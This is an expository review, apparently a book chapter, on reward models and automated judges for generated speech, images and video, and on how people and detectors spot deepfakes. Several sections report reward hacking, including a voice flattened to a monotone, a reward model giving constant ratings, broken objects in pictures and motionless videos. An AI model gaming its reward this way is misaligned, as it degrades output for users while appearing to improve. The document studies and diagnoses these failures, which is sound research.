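*SpeechJudge* trained two reward models on 42,000 of its clip pairs. Both start from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts sound as well as text. The first is a plain Bradley–Terry model, which gives each clip a single score. The second, SpeechJudge-GRM, takes both clips at once, writes an assessment of their intonation, pacing and articulation, and then scores each from 1 to 10.

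Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first judged the 42,000 pairs of clips and explained its answers. In the first stage of training, SpeechJudge-GRM learned to imitate Gemini's explanations for the 25,000 pairs on which Gemini agreed with the human choice. In the second stage, which used the other 17,000 pairs, SpeechJudge-GRM received a reward of 1 for choosing the clip that people had chosen and −1 for choosing the other, whatever reasons it gave.

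| Reward model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before this training | 60.6% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 72.7% |
| SpeechJudge-GRM after imitation | 75.3% |
| SpeechJudge-GRM after both stages | 77.2% |
| The same, with a majority vote over ten answers | 79.4% |

The test used only the clearest cases, 1,000 pairs on which all the human annotators had agreed. The 69.0% agreement between annotators also covered pairs that people disputed, so SpeechJudge-GRM's 77.2% doesn't mean that it judges better than a person. Its lead over the Bradley–Terry model is 4.5 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about four.

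Many of SpeechJudge-GRM's remaining errors followed a pattern. People often preferred a lively voice with slight background noise, while the model chose a cleaner but more robotic one. It sometimes chose a flat reading with perfect pronunciation, and marked down highly emotional speech that people thought suited the style. When two clips differed only slightly, its choices were close to random.

Both reward models were less accurate when the synthetic voices were better. The researchers paired 500 recordings by two voice actors with copies from a commercial voice-cloning service. The Bradley–Terry model chose the human recording 50.4% of the time, and SpeechJudge-GRM chose it 62.4% of the time. The researchers assumed that the human recording was always more natural, but listeners might have found some of the copies more natural too. Still, a reward model trained only on comparisons between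 synthetic voices may be unreliable once a voice sounds nearly human.

### Using SpeechJudge to train a voice

The researchers then trained a new text-to-speech system in four ways. The table shows how much more natural each version sounded than the original in a comparison test and how often it read the text accurately.

| Training | Gain in naturalness | Text read accurately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% |
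| Existing pairs chosen for intelligibility | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 87% |
| SpeechJudge's human-labelled pairs | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 91% |
| The intelligibility pairs, relabelled by SpeechJudge-GRM | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 91% |
| SpeechJudge-GRM judging new clips during training | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 90% |

The listeners were speech-synthesis researchers with at least two years' experience in the field. They judged 70 samples per system, and each sample received at least three ratings. Specialists may notice small improvements that the public would miss, but they may also have expectations about which methods work.

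All four kinds of training made the voice more natural, but the evidence that rewarding naturalness works better than rewarding intelligibility is weaker. The highest gain was only 0.07 points above the gain from the intelligibility pairs, with a margin of error of about 0.11 on that difference. All four versions also made fewer word errors, so much of the improvement in naturalness may have come from clearer words.

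### Training Meta's live voice assistant

Shen and colleagues used their reward model, GSRM, to train a live voice assistant. Voice actors recorded 9,200 prompts, and the assistant produced four spoken answers to each. GSRM rated each answer several times for intonation, pacing, expressiveness, simplicity of language and other qualities, and the average rating was the answer's reward. The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average for its group of four, and less likely if below. The usual small penalty for departing from the assistant's original behaviour kept it close to that behaviour.

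Five human raters then judged each pair of answers from the trained assistant and the original on 50 new prompts. The researchers removed outlying ratings and took a majority vote. The trained assistant sounded more natural on 82% of the prompts and the original on 12%, with ties on the other 6%. The trained version also won on tone (74% to 18%), pacing (60% to 10%) and intonation (66% to 16%).

These gains are far too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 prompts. But the 82% is the share of prompts on which most of the five raters preferred the trained assistant, not the share of raters who preferred it. If each rater independently preferred it 69% of the time, the result would be about the same. The raters also judged much the same qualities that GSRM had rewarded. They did not judge whether the answers were correct or useful, so the comparison doesn't show whether training made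 the answers better or worse in those respects.

GSRM helped a lot even though its ratings matched people's only moderately well. Training used four answers to each of 9,200 prompts, which gave random errors in the reward many chances to cancel out. Training could still have reinforced consistent errors. For example, GSRM's average counts the intensity of expression as much as its appropriateness, so the assistant could have raised its reward by sounding more dramatic in every situation. People preferred the assistant's tone, which suggests that it did not do so to an obvious degree.

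A model did exploit its reward elsewhere in the project. Shen and colleagues trained GSRM itself by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for the difference between its rating and the human one. GSRM began giving nearly the same rating to every clip, and its correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.01. The average human ratings differed little between clips, so a constant middling rating was seldom far off. A formula that gave high rewards only for close matches raised the correlation to 0.27, still below the 0.47 from ordinary training on examples.

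### A voice that became clear and flat

This kind of failure is called *reward hacking*. A model raises its score without getting better at what the developers wanted, and sometimes gets worse. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) describes a clear example in speech. Shin, Ahn and colleagues trained a Korean call-centre voice with a reward that was highest when a speech recogniser transcribed the voice correctly and with confidence.

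In a separate blind listening test, 27 people compared pairs of clips from nine systems and chose the clip with the more natural pitch and flow. The researchers converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

| Version of the voice | Character errors | Elo rating |
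|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| Trained on transcription | 2.20% | 754 |
| Trained on transcription and similarity to the speaker | 42.63% | 879 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

Training on transcription produced the most accurate voice in the test, but listeners liked it least. Its pitch varied less than before, and it sounded close to monotone. The Elo ratings imply that listeners would choose the original about 91% of the time. The reward did not use human judgments, so human judges were not at fault. A recogniser can transcribe monotone speech perfectly well, so the reward did not penalise flat intonation. Adding a reward for similarity to the speaker caused a further problem, as the voice often failed to stop after it had finished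 the text.

Training the voice on human preferences with direct preference optimization avoided most of this damage, even though people compared only 200 pairs in each round. However, the researchers started from the original voice, not the flattened one, so the experiment doesn't show that 200 pairs can repair a flattened voice. Only the second round scored above the original. Its 40-point lead corresponds to 56% of votes, which could easily be luck with about 130 votes per system.

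*EmphTTS* (2026) cites the same flattening and adds a separate reward for emphasis. But transcription rewards don't always flatten a voice. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar reward and reports more natural speech, and the intelligibility pairs in the *SpeechJudge* experiment also improved naturalness.

The voices' error rates before training may explain the difference. The original voice in the *SpeechJudge* experiment had an average word error rate of 11.7% on a test that included difficult sentences, and correcting so many errors would probably make any voice sound more natural. Shin and colleagues' voice was already about 97% accurate by character, so further training may have gained most by making the delivery more uniform. Testing this explanation would require training voices with different error rates on the same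 reward.

### Attractive pictures with broken objects

Reward models for images can favour attractive pictures over realistic ones. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, including HPS, a model trained on people's choices between pictures. Training on HPS produced vivid colours that often looked unreal. With every reward, the generator also made pictures with faults such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

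To test whether the rewards penalised such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were made for the same prompt, and human annotators had identified a structural fault in only one of them. This table shows how well several reward models distinguished the faulty pictures from the others, with ties counted as half.

| Reward model | Scored the intact picture higher |
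|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
| HPS | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| MANIQA | 39% |
| ArtifactReward (built for this task) | 80% |

HPS scored the intact picture above the broken one only slightly more often than chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA scored the broken picture higher more often than chance would explain. Training a generator on any of these three scores would do little to discourage errors such as a sixth finger.

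Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a vision model to check whether a picture contains anything unrealistic. They refined the wording of the model's prompt using about 200 example pictures. When they added ArtifactReward to HPS, the generator's realism score on the WISE image benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

On the same benchmark, though, training on HPS alone had raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. The flawed reward therefore improved the pictures on average, unless the benchmark fails to detect the same faults. The aesthetic score rose by 0.23, but realism rose by only 0.10. With longer training, several measures of the HPS-trained generator began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

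The weakness may come from the people whose votes trained HPS or from the model itself. The voters may have chosen colourful pictures without noticing broken objects, or they may have rejected the broken objects while the model learned only about the colours. Asking new voters to choose between the same 202 pairs, without mentioning faults, would help show which explanation is right.

### Videos that stop moving

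Video generators trained on preferences often produce less movement. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) trace this to how people choose between clips. Current generators make slow scenes cleanly but tend to distort limbs or flicker in scenes with a lot of motion. People often choose a clean, nearly still clip over a lively one with visible flaws.

A single vote, however reasonable, can't record that someone liked a clip's movement but disliked a distorted arm. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the pairs so that both clips had similar movement. They added random noise to a real video twice and had the generator restore both versions. The results differed mainly in detail, so people could no longer choose the cleaner clip simply by choosing the one with less movement.

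The researchers also asked people to judge short segments, such as one second each, instead of whole clips. In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip was better in some segments and worse in others, which a single vote would have hidden. With a third as many labelled pairs, the new method produced videos with much more motion than ordinary preference training did, and matched it on picture quality and on following the prompt.

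A reward model can also suppress motion by itself. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) trained a video generator using ImageReward, which scores still pictures. Applying ImageReward to randomly selected frames reduced the measured degree of motion by more than ten percentage points. A single frame doesn't show whether anything is moving, so the generator could earn a high reward from a series of attractive, nearly identical frames. The robot that only seemed to grasp an object exploited a similar gap, but in that case the human judges lacked the information.

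*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) examines the same problem in video editing programs. It notes that the developers of another generator, LongCat-Video, found that rewards led to static output. The developers combined several rewards to counter this. Combining rewards makes exploitation harder if the rewards have different weaknesses, but Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with an object detector only partly solved the problem for images, because neither reliably penalised broken objects.

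*SoliReward* (2025) changes both the labels and the loss. Annotators answer a yes-or-no question about one video at a time, and the researchers build pairs from the answers, including ties. Ties can teach a reward model which differences should not affect the score. The *SpeechJudge* researchers discarded ties, which removed some noise but also this information.

### Telling faulty labels from faulty rewards

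Showing the same controlled pairs to people and to a reward model can help show whether a fault comes from the human ratings or from the model. Huo and colleagues did this with five automated judges, including SpeechJudge-GRM. The judges preferred the louder clip 58% of the time and the listeners 61%, so a reward model trained on these listeners' choices would probably learn to favour loudness even if it learned them perfectly. But when two sentences differed only in how rich their wording was, the judges preferred the richer one 71% of the time and the listeners only 55%. The judges also slightly favoured happy speech over neutral speech (53%), whereas the listeners chose happy speech only 41% of the time. These two differences mainly reflect faults in the judges. The human sample was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap for richer wording.

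If human judges favour something irrelevant, developers have to change what the judges hear or see, for example by equalising loudness or matching the amount of movement. If the reward model predicts the judges' choices inaccurately, more labels can help, especially for the kinds of output it scores wrongly. Developers can also add a second reward or stop training earlier.

New human judgments of the trained generator are essential for finding faults in the reward. Shin and colleagues' flattened voice had their best error rate, and only the listening test revealed the damage. But new listeners who share the earlier listeners' preference for loud clips would approve of a voice or song generator that had only learned to be loud. Developers therefore also need to measure properties such as loudness, pitch range and movement directly, before and after training.

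## Help from practice, detectors and automated judges

A few minutes of training can make people better at recognising generated pictures, but the gains vary widely between experiments. Some had no untrained group, so their participants may have improved partly because they had already done the task once.

### Training with pictures

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to one of five kinds of training or to none. The five kinds were written tips, the same tips with example pictures, a game of clicking on errors, ten practice pictures with feedback, and a short explanation of how image generators work. Everyone then judged five real pictures and ten generated ones. Training made people up to 13 percentage points better at recognising generated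 pictures without making them more suspicious of real ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. But 13 points is the best result from five kinds of training, so a repeat would probably show a smaller gain.

Other training has worked partly by making people suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, 184 people judged faces twice, and some of them had a short training session in between. The trained group ended up 2.79 points more accurate than the untrained group. Trained people became better at recognising synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones. Geissler and colleagues cite two other studies in which tips had the same side effect.

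Training seems to help more when it covers the generator that made the fakes. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave 524 people either a general course on fake faces or a shorter one about a single generator. Each person saw fakes from only one generator, and the shorter course always covered that one. The table shows the change in accuracy on single pictures, in percentage points.

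| Generator | General course | Course on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | +11.1 | +10.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | +6.7 | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD | +4.5 | +13.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −6.8 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | +0.6 | +11.9 |

Without an untrained group, these figures can't separate the effect of training from the effects of practice or a difference in difficulty between the two tests. The comparison between the courses is more reliable because Guo and colleagues assigned people to them at random and used the same pictures for both. On average, the specific courses raised accuracy by about eight points more than the general one.

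The general course may have lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion pictures by teaching people to look for the wrong faults, such as accessories that don't match on both sides of the face. In the researchers' sample, more than half of the glasses from each of the first three generators in the table were mismatched, but none from Stable Diffusion or GPT-5 were. Someone who finds nothing wrong with the glasses may conclude that the picture is real.

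Outside a test, people seldom know which generator made a picture, so they can't choose the matching course. The general course's average gain of only about three points is therefore a better guide to what training would achieve in practice.

Five months later, 342 of the participants took the second test again without repeating the course. Their accuracy had not fallen significantly, though they may have remembered some of the pictures. Geissler and colleagues avoided this problem in their retest after two weeks by using pictures that participants hadn't seen.

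Unusual skill with faces doesn't seem to make training more effective. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tips and feedback helped ordinary viewers and people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces by similar amounts. Untrained ordinary viewers did worse than chance because they tended to mistake generated faces for real ones, so some of the benefit may have come from correcting that tendency.

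Researchers disagree about whether to teach people to look for individual flaws. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, call such training largely ineffective and instead teach people to use their overall impression of a face. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies published by the end of 2023 and found that attempts to improve people's detection had mixed results. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that one reason is that a list of flaws can help people with one generator and mislead them about the next.

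### Training with voices

The evidence that training helps is weaker for voices. Before the test, Mai and colleagues gave half of their listeners five clips labelled as fake, which they could play as often as they liked. The other half wrote about possible uses of synthetic speech. Listeners caught about 73% of the fakes regardless of training, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake audio already fools people nearly 25 percent of the time*.

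Five examples are not much practice, and the listeners got no feedback on their own answers. Players of the online speech game did get feedback and improved over about 20 rounds, but the game had no comparison group. The brief training that changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech did not improve their answers. A bank that wants to train its clerks would therefore have to test the training against an untrained group and with voices from generators the course didn't cover.

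### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

Detectors can also fail on generators that they weren't trained to recognise. A detector gives each clip a score for how likely it is to be fake. Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random real clip. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC is equivalent to the share of real–fake pairs that a judge gets right, so researchers can compare detectors and people directly.

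Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on an older collection of altered faces. The detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on CelebDF++, another collection of altered faces, but only between 44.0% and 69.7% on the fully generated videos of DF26. The detector that scored highest on CelebDF++ scored 49.8% on DF26, which is no better than guessing.

Viewers' sensitivity on DF26 corresponds to picking out the fake in about 71% of real-fake pairs, which is about as good as the best detector and better than the other eight. The next table compares viewers with two detectors on some of the generators. The figures for viewers are calculated from the share of fakes they caught and the 24% of real clips they called fake.

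| Generator | People | GenD-PE | PwTF-DVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 84% | 67% | 35% |
| Wan 2.6 | 84% | 88% | 72% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68% | 77% | 27% |
| Wan 2.2, from a real opening frame | 58% | 66% | 88% |
| LTX 2.3, from a real opening frame | 51% | 82% | 80% |

A score well below 50% means the detector usually rated the real clips as more fake than the generated ones. Reversing PwTF-DVD's verdicts on Veo 3.1 would give 73%, but nobody would know to do this without first testing it on Veo.

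People and detectors evidently use different clues. Viewers could not tell the LTX clips from real ones, but both detectors could, while viewers did better than either detector on Grok Imagine. Combining their judgments could therefore help. If two judges with sensitivities *d*₁ and *d*₂ make independent errors, the best way of combining their impressions gives

combined *d′* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²)

The viewers' *d′* on DF26 was 0.77, and the best detector's score corresponds to a *d′* of 0.73. Together they would reach a *d′* of 1.06 and get about 77% of pairs right, compared with about 70% for either alone.

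Training a detector on newer videos can help a lot, but not reliably. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips of official statements from one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on other kinds of scene. Its score rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo 3.1, but fell from 86.5% to 67.0% on the LTX clips made from a real frame. The average over all the generators rose from 76.0% to 82.3%. Retraining on LTX clips instead lowered the average to 72.3%. A high score on known generators, such as the 94.5% in the speech game, is therefore not enough to show how well a detector will do on a new one.

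### When people see a detector's verdict

A detector's advice helps only if people follow it when it is right more often than when it is wrong. Suppose a moderator working alone is right about 65% of clips. A detector is right about 90% of clips from familiar generators but only 50% of those from new ones, and the moderator simply accepts its verdict on a random 70% of clips. With familiar generators, the moderator's accuracy rises to

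0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 65% = 82.5%

With new generators, it falls to 54.5%. In this invented example, the detector does more harm than good once new generators account for more than about 62% of the clips. The moderator could avoid the harm by ignoring the detector when it was unreliable, but would need a way to tell when that was.

In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh, Epstein and colleagues showed people a detector's prediction for each video. People with this help were more accurate than either unaided people or the detector alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate. The size of these effects would probably differ with current generators, because different videos are now difficult for both people and detectors.

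A useful detector should come with its test results for each generator, as well as a score for the clip. A moderator who sees "92% fake" may think there is a 92% chance that the clip is fake, but that reading is right only if the detector is accurate on clips of that kind.

### Automated judges on easy pairs

Automated judges are useful mainly because they are cheap and fast. Some are *score predictors*, trained to estimate a clip's MOS. Others are general AI models that accept audio and answer written questions about it, such as which of two clips sounds more natural.

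The benchmark SpeechJudge-Eval measures how often automated judges agree with people about how natural speech sounds. *SpeechJudge* reports these results for models and measures not trained on its human preference data.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 67.4% |
| Kimi-Audio, the best open model | 67.0% |
| Content Enjoyment, the best score predictor | 60.8% |
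| Choosing the clip with fewer wrong words | 57.9% |
| UTMOS, a widely used score predictor | 53.7% |
| AASIST, a deepfake detector | 46.7% |
| ADV, another deepfake detector | 38.3% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. For the two detectors, the researchers assumed that the clip rated less likely to be fake would sound more natural. ADV's 38.3% means people usually preferred the clip it rated more likely to be fake. Evidently, a voice can sound better to people even when a program can more easily detect that it is fake.

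The benchmark's pairs are easier than usual because it keeps only those on which every annotator agreed. Annotators agreed completely on 51.5% of the full data set. A judge that was right on 69% of those pairs and guessed on the rest would match people on about 60% of ordinary pairs. The real figure could be higher, since some disputed pairs still have a clear majority, but 69.1% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use.

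### Position and length

*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on a wider range of tasks. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o Audio averaged 60.2% on six kinds of comparison, including pronunciation, speaking rate and sound quality. Joining the clips into one recording and adding four worked examples raised the average to 66.9%. Two people who did the same tasks averaged 76.2%. The gap was largest for speaking rate, where people were right 77.8% of the time and the model 55.3%.

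Some of the model's errors came from the order of the clips. When Manakul and colleagues played the pairs in both orders, GPT-4o Audio picked the second clip as the faster one both times in 49.2% of the speaking-rate pairs, so its answer in these cases depended only on position. The bias was stronger when the two clips were closer in quality, so it affects the close comparisons that developers most need help with.

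The researchers also took pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated equally good and turned them into speech. All the models they tested tended to favor the longer answer.

Playing each pair in both orders and averaging the results prevents position from favouring either clip. But if the judge picks whichever clip plays second both times, the results don't show which is better. Length bias needs a different remedy, because the longer answer is longer in either order.

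Despite these faults, automated judges can rank whole systems well. In one test with 13 voice systems, the ranking from the best judging set-up had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ranking. A preference for long answers does little harm to such a ranking if no system's answers are consistently longer, but it could distort the ranking if a developer made one system more talkative.

### Biases that judges share with people

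Huo and colleagues audited six automated judges in their experiments on loudness, wording and emotion. Four, including the two *SpeechJudge* reward models, were specially trained to rate speech, and the other two were general Gemini models. Five could compare pairs of clips, while the sixth could only score one clip at a time.

The clips in each pair differed in one controlled way. The researchers changed the volume of 80 synthetic sentences and made synthetic recordings of a shorter and a wordier version of 149 others, keeping the meaning the same. They also used 800 recordings of ten people reading the same sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. The automated judges received every pair in both orders. For comparison, 15 people gave 449 answers about 60 of the pairs. The table shows how often each group chose the first-named kind of clip, counting a tie as half.

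| Comparison | People | Five judges, average | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six decibels louder, against the original | 0.612 | 0.578 | 0.541–0.616 |
| Wordier, against shorter | 0.547 | 0.707 | 0.570–0.846 |
| Happy, against neutral | 0.407 | 0.531 | 0.470–0.598 |
| Sad, against neutral | 0.217 | 0.403 | 0.328–0.555 |

Automated judges and people both prefer louder speech, but mostly just the automated judges prefer wordier speech. People may have had no preference about wordiness, because the confidence interval for their result, 0.464 to 0.627, includes 0.5.

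The judges preferred wordier speech, not just longer recordings. When Huo and colleagues padded the shorter sentence with silence, the judges chose the padded version over the unpadded one at a rate of only 0.41. When the sentence was played twice, they chose the repeated version at a rate of 0.46. But they still preferred the wordier sentence to a padded one of equal duration, at a rate of 0.70. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore position and length only reduced its preference for wordier speech from 0.701 to 0.695.

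People and automated judges both preferred neutral speech to sad speech, although the automated judges did so less strongly. Three of the five automated judges favoured happy speech, while people leaned towards neutral. These preferences aren't necessarily mistakes, because the right delivery depends on the words. For example, a judge should prefer a sad reading of bad news to a cheerful one.

Scoring clips one at a time often hid judges' preferences. For example, SQ-LLM, an automated judge, gave the original and louder clips the same scores but chose the louder ones at a rate of 0.591 in direct comparisons. A developer who checked only the single scores would have concluded that volume didn't affect its judgments.

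### Explanations that leave out the cause

Five of the judges also explain their choices, but the explanations seldom mention what changed between the clips. In Huo and colleagues' loudness test, the explanations from one judge, UniSRM, never used the words "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and fewer than 1% mentioned amplitude, level or decibels. All of them used general terms such as "naturalness" or "prosody" (the rhythm and melody of speech). Even when a whole sentence played twice, four judges mentioned the repetition in only 6% to 28% of their explanations.

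One explanation did describe real differences, but its conclusion was wrong. The same person was recorded reading "One two three, where is your breakfast" in a neutral voice and a sad one. SpeechJudge-GRM's explanation described the sad recording as slower and flatter, and labelled it robotic. The model gave it 2 out of 10, compared with 9 for the neutral recording.

A model's written explanation is a poor aid to a human reviewer when it leaves out a feature of the sound, such as volume. A reviewer who reads that a clip won for its "smooth pacing" has no reason to check the volume. The omission doesn't prove that the model ignored the volume, since the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the score.

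### Testing judges with known flaws

Automated judges also miss errors that listeners hear easily. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) added accent errors to synthetic Japanese speech by swapping high and low pitch, which can change a Japanese word's meaning. One version had errors in 10–20% of its phrases and another in 80–90%. The researchers then compared ratings from 15 native speakers with those from six score predictors.

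The listeners' mean opinion score fell from 4.00 without errors to 3.19 with a few and 2.16 with many, while none of the predictors' scores changed by more than 0.1. Yet the same predictors mostly ranked noise, clipping and heavy compression much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.96.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Takagi and colleagues told listeners to consider rhythm and melody, and none of the predictors had been trained on Japanese speech. But developers use these predictors for many languages, and all six would have passed a voice that got nearly every accent wrong.

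Five of the six predictors also favoured people with lower voices. Across 20 real speakers, the correlations between pitch and these predictors' scores ranged from −0.53 to −0.79, compared with −0.06 for listeners' scores. A team that used one of these five predictors to choose voices could end up favouring deep voices even though listeners showed almost no preference for them.

Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, tested a wider range of flaws. They made 860 clips covering ten kinds of error, such as a wrong sound, stress on the wrong syllable, a pause in the wrong place or a change of speaker halfway through. Three linguists labelled the clips, and the researchers kept equal numbers of clips with and without each kind of error. They then tested four score predictors and four general audio models.

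The two kinds of judge missed different faults. Score predictors reacted to inserted glitches and unnatural speed, but none reliably detected wrong sounds, misplaced word stress or badly placed pauses. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected wrong sounds and misplaced stress when it had the intended text, but often missed other faults. Its best result for wrong sounds was a correlation of 0.51 with the linguists' labels. Half the clips were faulty, so this means it classified at most about 76% of all clips correctly.

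More detailed instructions helped only sometimes. Describing all ten kinds of error made Gemini better at finding word-level faults when it didn't have the text. But when the models had to judge each kind of error separately, two of the four gave almost every clip full marks.

Flaws that researchers insert to test a judge are usually cleaner and more obvious than the ones generators make by themselves. A judge that misses them will probably miss subtler ones too, but a judge that catches them may still miss faults in ordinary use. The tests also cover only the faults researchers thought to insert.

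### Checking a judge against unreliable people

Developers usually validate an automated judge by measuring its agreement with human judges, whose errors can make it look either worse or better than it is. Random human errors make it look worse. If a judge is right about a share *a* of pairs, human labels are right about a share *q*, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

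If the judge is right 80% of the time (*a*) and the people are right 90% of the time (*q*), they agree only 74% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with the people 90% of the time, and a judge could exceed that only by luck or by making the same mistakes as they do.

An automated judge that shares people's biases looks better when it is validated by its agreement with them. Suppose two clips differ only in loudness and 61% of people choose the louder one, as in Huo and colleagues' test. A judge that always picks the louder clip agrees with 61% of the answers, while one that ignores loudness and picks at random agrees with 50%.

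Pairs with a known answer avoid this problem. If two clips differ only in volume, a judge of speech quality should have no preference, whatever people choose. If two clips are identical except for a mispronounced word in one, a judge of pronunciation should prefer the other. The answer comes from how the researchers made the clips, so unreliable listeners can't distort it.

People are still needed to decide which flaws matter. Bamgbose and colleagues scored judges against the linguists' majority verdict rather than the researchers' record of the flaws they had inserted, so that judges were not penalised for missing a flaw that nobody can hear. The linguists agreed only moderately about some flaws, with an alpha of 0.47 for intonation compared with 0.82 for word stress. A low score on intonation is therefore weaker evidence against a judge than a low score on stress.

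A moderation team could test human reviewers in the same way, by adding clean clips and clips with inserted faults to the ordinary queue and measuring the hit rate and false-alarm rate. Telling reviewers which faults they missed would also give them the kind of feedback that reduced lapses of attention in Mackworth's experiments.
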